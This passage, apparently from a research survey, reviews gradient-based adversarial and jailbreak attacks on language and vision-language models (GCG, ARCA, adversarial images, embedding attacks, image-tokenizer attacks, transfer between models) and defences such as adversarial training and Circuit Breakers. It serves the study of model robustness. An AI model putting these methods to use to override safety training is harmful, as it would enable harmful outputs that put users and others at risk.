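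Howe and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family. They turned ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, judging film reviews and deciding whether two passwords match. The attacker added a suffix of 10 tokens with GCG or 25 with BEAST. They counted an attack only if the model had classified the original text correctly. A few nonsense tokens at the end of a film review don't change the reviewer's opinion, so these tests largely avoid the dispute over whether the original label still applies to an altered text.

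Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say whether one word is longer than another. Results for the Qwen models were similarly mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

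Size had a more consistent effect among safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, where each larger model was harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training, and their experiments with adversarial training support this. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to bring the success rate down to a given level, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall.

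An attacker can respond by searching for longer. In every setting, the success rate rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship has roughly the form

attack compute = c × (training compute)ᵇ

and b was below 1 for every model size. If b were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. The constant c was larger for larger models, though, so attacks on them cost more for the same amount of training. If that continues, attacks on very large models could eventually cost more than the defence. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

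Training that needs less computation would also help the defender. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) perturb the numbers inside the model instead of searching for tokens. This cuts the computation per training step by a further 29.6% compared with earlier methods of this kind, with a moderate loss of robustness.

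Protection against one attack carried over only partly to others. Models of all sizes trained against GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST. When the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, but small ones lost much of theirs. When the tokens were at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

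## Models that accept both images and text

Many language models now accept images as well as text, so an attacker can pursue the same goal through either input. Experiments on these models are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of continuous and discrete inputs, because the model and the goal can stay fixed while the input changes. In most of these experiments, the goal is to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse or write offensive text.

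In most open models of this kind, a small network called a projector connects the image encoder to the language model by converting image embeddings into the form the language model uses for tokens. Every step has a usable gradient, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients from the model's output back to the pixels.

### Pictures succeeded where text attacks failed

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested attacks on both images and text. For text, they searched for 30 tokens that, placed before or after a user's question, would make the model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They searched with GBDA, the relaxation method from the previous section, and ARCA, a more general and stronger relative of HotFlip.

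| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna (fine-tuned to avoid such output) | 6% | 8% | 1% |

The image attack ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, starting from an image of random noise. It succeeded every time on all four models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

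The two tests used slightly different models. The text attacks ran on Vicuna alone, while MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA combine Vicuna with an image encoder. MiniGPT-4 leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged, so the difference is small for that model.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) reports a closer comparison, running an image attack and a text attack on MiniGPT-4 with the same loss. An image takes up 32 token positions in this model, so the text attack could choose 32 tokens. The text attack used AutoPrompt and took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but its final loss was still higher than that of an image attack limited to ε = 16/255.

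They then combined each adversarial input with 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier checked the outputs.

| Input added to the prompts | Outputs with a toxic attribute |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary picture | 34.8% |
| Adversarial picture, ε = 16/255 | 53.6% |
| Adversarial picture, ε = 32/255 | 59.4% |
| Adversarial picture, ε = 64/255 | 67.2% |
| Adversarial picture, no limit | 66.0% |
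| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 54.8% |

By this measure, the text did about as well as the most tightly limited picture, despite its higher loss. The text did worse when people judged the replies to 40 harmful requests. For requests about violence or crime, the model complied 50.1% of the time with an ordinary picture, 84.0% with an unlimited adversarial picture and 24.0% with the adversarial text. The researchers warned that better discrete searches might narrow the gap.

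### A test with known solutions

The text attacks could have failed either because no 30-token text would have worked on Vicuna or because such texts existed and the searches failed to find them. Carlini and colleagues built a test to distinguish these explanations, using tasks they knew had a solution.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, which is small enough to run millions of times. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", whatever comes before. But if the preceding text is "The first name [", it may write a closing bracket instead. For each of many such prompts, they tried up to a million preceding texts and noted outputs that appeared about once in a million tries. An attack then had to find any preceding text that produced the rare output.

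ARCA solved 11.1% of these tasks and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, the rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. The tasks were not especially hard. If one text in a million works, three million random guesses will include a solution 95% of the time. In the smallest tasks, the attacker chose two tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. At that rate, about 2,500 of the 2.5 billion possible texts would work.

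Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that a better search would also find texts that overcome safety training. GCG appeared the following month and made Vicuna-7B output most of the target strings exactly. GBDA succeeded on none with the same number of tokens, so the difference came from the search method, not the number of possible texts.

### Room for change or ease of search?

Pictures might still be easier to attack because they offer more to change. The room can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs that the attacker may use. Each extra bit doubles that number. For a 224 by 224 colour picture at ε = 8/255, with 17 allowed levels per value, and for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the room is:

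- picture: 224 × 224 × 3 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits
- text: 20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 300 bits

The image gives an attacker about 2,000 times as many bits to vary as the text does. To match the text, an experimenter would have to limit the changes to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which has 75 color values at 4.09 bits each, or about 307 bits. The comparisons above changed both the number of bits and the continuity of the input, so they can't show which of the two made the image attacks more effective. Giving both attacks 32 token positions doesn't solve this, because a projector can put far more different embeddings in each position than a vocabulary can.

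Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, varied the room directly. He worked with text-only models but let the attacker add any perturbation to the embeddings of the first a tokens, as if they were pixels without a limit on ε. The attacker had to make the model write a random sequence of tokens exactly. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to a:

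t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here f is the share of the numbers in each embedding that the attacker controls, and n is the number of different texts for which one perturbation has to work, each with its own target sequence. The constant κ, which depends on the model, was 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 128 for one with 1.4 billion, so a single embedding in the larger model could determine more than 100 output tokens.

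Controlling half of each embedding had the same effect as controlling half as many embeddings. The input was continuous throughout these experiments, and only the amount of it that the attacker controlled changed, so they are good evidence that this amount limits how much of the output an attacker can determine.

Fort then attacked the smallest Pythia model through real tokens. Each of its embeddings consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while a token from its vocabulary of 50,304 carries 15.6 bits. To compare the two attacks, he calculated how many bits of input it takes to control one bit of output:

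- embeddings: 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7
- tokens: 1 / 0.12 ≈ 8.3

| | Embeddings | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room per position | 8,192 bits | 15.6 bits |
| Output tokens controlled per position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

An embedding holds about 520 times as many bits as a token and gives the attacker about 200 times as much control over the model's output. Fort concludes that the difference in bits explains most of the difference in attack strength. Per bit, tokens were 2.6 times as effective as embeddings, which he thinks makes sense because the model was trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary embeddings.

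The two figures match less closely than they appear to. Fort counts all 16 bits of every number, but the model may hardly respond to the smallest differences. If only 6 of the 16 bits affect the model, the figure for embeddings falls to 8.1, almost the same as for tokens. The token search also picked tokens one at a time without revising earlier choices, so a better search would probably need fewer tokens.

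The number of tokens a suffix can control depends heavily on the target text. GCG's 20-token suffixes forced strings that averaged 16 tokens, whereas at 0.12 output tokens per input token they would control only two or three. GCG's target strings were ordinary English, in which each token is much easier to predict than in Fort's random sequences, so the attacker had to supply less information. The two experiments also used different models.

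Searching for adversarial tokens is much harder than searching for adversarial embeddings, even though the two give similar control per bit. Fort's attack on embeddings took 300 gradient steps. His token attack tried the whole vocabulary at every position, and to force a single output token half the time it needed about 12 positions, or some 590,000 runs of the model. Together with the known-solution test, this suggests that the amount of room in the input limits how much output an attacker can control, while continuity separately makes finding an input that controls it take much less computation.

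### Why optimised embeddings fail as text

An attacker can optimise embeddings with little compute, but chatbot users can submit only text. The attacker must therefore replace each optimised embedding with the nearest token, and this rounding usually makes the attack fail.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single embedding to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer. When they placed it before each of 50 maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the 4,000-token limit on every problem, compared with 2% of problems without the attack. When they replaced the embedding with that of the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

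The attack still worked after small changes to the optimised embedding, but rounding changed the embedding too much. Zhang and colleagues checked this by taking two embeddings that worked and testing points on the straight line between them. The attack worked near both ends of the line, but after rounding it failed at every point, including the ends.

The number of bits helps explain why. In Fort's small model, an embedding has 8,192 bits and a token has 15.6, so rounding an embedding to a token discards more than 99.8% of the bits available to the search. Also, nothing makes the search end near one of the relatively few embeddings that correspond to tokens.

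Zhang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They added random noise during the search, to find an embedding that tolerated larger changes. The search still succeeded with noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of the values in the model's own embeddings, but the result failed after rounding.
- They rounded the embedding every 300 steps and then continued the search. The loss recovered each time, but it jumped again at the next rounding, and the jumps did not get smaller.
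- They measured distance in other ways, or reduced the number of dimensions before looking for the nearest token. The rounded embeddings still failed.

The first remedy may have failed because it has little effect in any particular direction, which is also why random noise rarely fools image classifiers. Rounding always moves the embedding towards ordinary tokens, where the model behaves normally.

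GCG avoids the problem because it tests real text at every step. An attacker who can submit a picture also avoids it, because models with a projector don't round the picture's embeddings to tokens. Fort therefore expected his results to matter in practice for models that accept pictures.

Rounding failures also weaken one argument for the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues. They reasoned that since adversarial images work, some embeddings must make the language model write harmful text, and some texts may then do the same. Zhang and colleagues show that an effective embedding need not have an effective token near it. The conjecture proved right for Vicuna, but GCG established this by finding such texts directly.

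### Models that turn pictures into tokens

In some newer models, an encoder converts the picture into a sequence of embeddings and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The language model then receives symbols from a finite set, as it does for text. If working on symbols were enough to make a model hard to attack, these models should resist adversarial pictures.

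Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that converting images to discrete tokens does not prevent adversarial attacks. The attacker can still change pixels by small amounts. With text, the attacker has to round changes to actual tokens before submitting them. An image tokenizer does the rounding itself, so every altered image is a valid input, and the attacker can check its effect after rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, but attackers can use a smooth approximation instead, as they did with image classifiers.

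The table gives average accuracies for three systems before and after Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained the tokenizer against adversarial images with ε = 8/255. FuseLIP embeds images and text in one space. UniTok is a tokenizer that can classify images by itself or supply a language model with image tokens.

| System and task | Original: no attack | Original: 2/255 | Original: 4/255 | Retrained: no attack | Retrained: 2/255 | Retrained: 4/255 |
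| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok, classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| UniTok with a language model, questions about pictures | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only the tokenizer, not the rest of the system. Their attack used no labels and often damaged image classifiers nearly as much as an attack on the whole system, though less so at small budgets. In some examples, it also made the language model describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen.

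Even the attacks that failed on the original FuseLIP models changed 125 or 126 of a picture's 128 tokens on average, so changing the tokens was not enough for an attack to succeed. Many different token sequences must therefore be nearly equivalent for these models, whereas replacing almost every word of a sentence at random would destroy its meaning. Although image tokens are discrete, many changes to them seem to act like small changes to a continuous input.

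The retrained tokenizers fit into the existing systems without any change to the language model. Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by five to eight percentage points. Training a whole classifier against attacks gave better protection on the task it was trained for, but its tokenizer was of little use for other tasks. On one retrieval task, accuracy without an attack fell from 71.8% to 15.2% with that tokenizer, compared with 60.4% for a tokenizer retrained without labels.

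Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, compared image attacks with GCG on Chameleon-7B, a safety-trained model that turns each image into 1,024 tokens. To obtain a gradient, they trained two small networks, either of which could replace the rounding step. The table gives success rates on 80 harmful requests.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the smooth replacement | With the real tokenizer |
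| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture, replacement that predicts tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Picture, replacement that predicts embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, 20 tokens of text | – | 63.8% |

The paper's claim that pictures outperform text is based on the left-hand column, where the best picture attack succeeded on six more requests than GCG. Those figures apply only to an attacker who can bypass the tokenizer when running the model. With the real tokenizer, the same pictures did worse than GCG, although they filled about 50 times as many token positions.

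More room to search therefore doesn't guarantee more success if the search relies on a poor approximation of the model. A search that checked each picture against the real tokenizer, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did, might have done better. However, most of their attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than overriding a refusal.

Rando and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes how a model internally represents harmful content. Although the defence was trained only on text, it reduced the success rates of the two picture attacks to 0.0% and 3.8%, and that of GCG to 10.0%. It often made the model write gibberish, so part of this protection came with a loss of useful answers.

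### Do the pictures work on other models?

Attackers who lack a model's weights need adversarial images that transfer from other models. Some images designed only to make a model misdescribe them do transfer to commercial models, but images designed to override refusals have transferred much less often.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They optimised images against one model at a time and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The images always worked on the attacked model, usually within 500 gradient steps. They had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the attacked model's image encoder or language model.

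Attacking eight models at once, the usual remedy for poor transfer, did not help either. The resulting images worked on all eight models but no others.

Transfer appeared only between close relatives:

- **Extra training data.** Some models had the same starting weights as the attacked model but learned from additional data. Their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.
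- **Longer training.** When developers continue to train a model, pictures built on the earlier version gradually stop working. After two further passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% measured without an attack.
- **A separate stage for the projector.** Pictures did not transfer to a model with the same starting weights whose projector had first gone through its own stage of training.

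Adversarial images optimized against eight closely related models worked almost as well on a ninth as on those eight. The exception was again the model with the separately trained projector. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends heavily on how the image encoder's output enters the language model.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* had reported more transfer. Images made using MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on a version of LLaVA that uses a different one. For each target model, these figures come from the most successful of four attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that toxicity rose but don't consider this full transfer, because writing something toxic is easier than giving useful help with a harmful request.

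Rando and colleagues compared adversarial images with adversarial text and found that the text transferred better to another model. They developed both attacks on Chameleon-7B and tested them on LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 8.8% of the harmful requests without an attack. The images raised this to 10.0%, and the best GCG suffix to 41.3%. Neither attack worked well on the larger Chameleon-30B, where the best suffix reached 6.3% and the images 0%.

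Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pictures may transfer badly to other models because they can be varied in too many ways. Their pictures had 512 by 512 pixels, each free to take any colour, which gives about 6.3 million bits, compared with fewer than 350 for a GCG suffix. On their account, a search with this much freedom can find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight at once, without using anything that other models share. Attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one, which supports this explanation.

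Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another explanation. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation, and show the difference with two networks that always give the same output. One computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers that represents the input. The other rotates this list and adjusts w to compensate. An altered input has the same effect on both networks, since they agree on every input. A perturbation δ added to the representation has different effects:

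- on the attacked network, the score rises by w·δ
- on the other network, it rises by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation

For a random rotation and the best possible δ, the effect on the other network is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, or about 1.2% for H = 4,096. Half the time, the effect is in the wrong direction.

Their experiments with language models fit this account. Optimised embeddings built on one model rarely worked on independently developed models with embeddings of the same length. They did transfer between 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose internal representations were almost identical. Text suffixes built on two vision-language models worked between 0% and 100% of the time on 14 others, depending on the model.

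Pixels are an input that all the models share, so by the paper's own definition a change to them should count as a change to the input. Gupta and colleagues instead treat pictures as changes to the representation, because the language model receives them only through the projector. Their measurements support this choice better than the proof does. Different models' projectors gave very different representations of the same pictures, and when the researchers optimised the projector's output instead of the pixels, the attack transferred to other models. These results agree with the earlier finding that a separately trained projector prevents transfer.

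Neither explanation rules out adversarial pictures that transfer between models, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly said they were not claiming that transfer is impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports pictures that override refusals on models not used to build them. It attributes the earlier failures to a loss function that made the pictures fit the surrogate model too closely.
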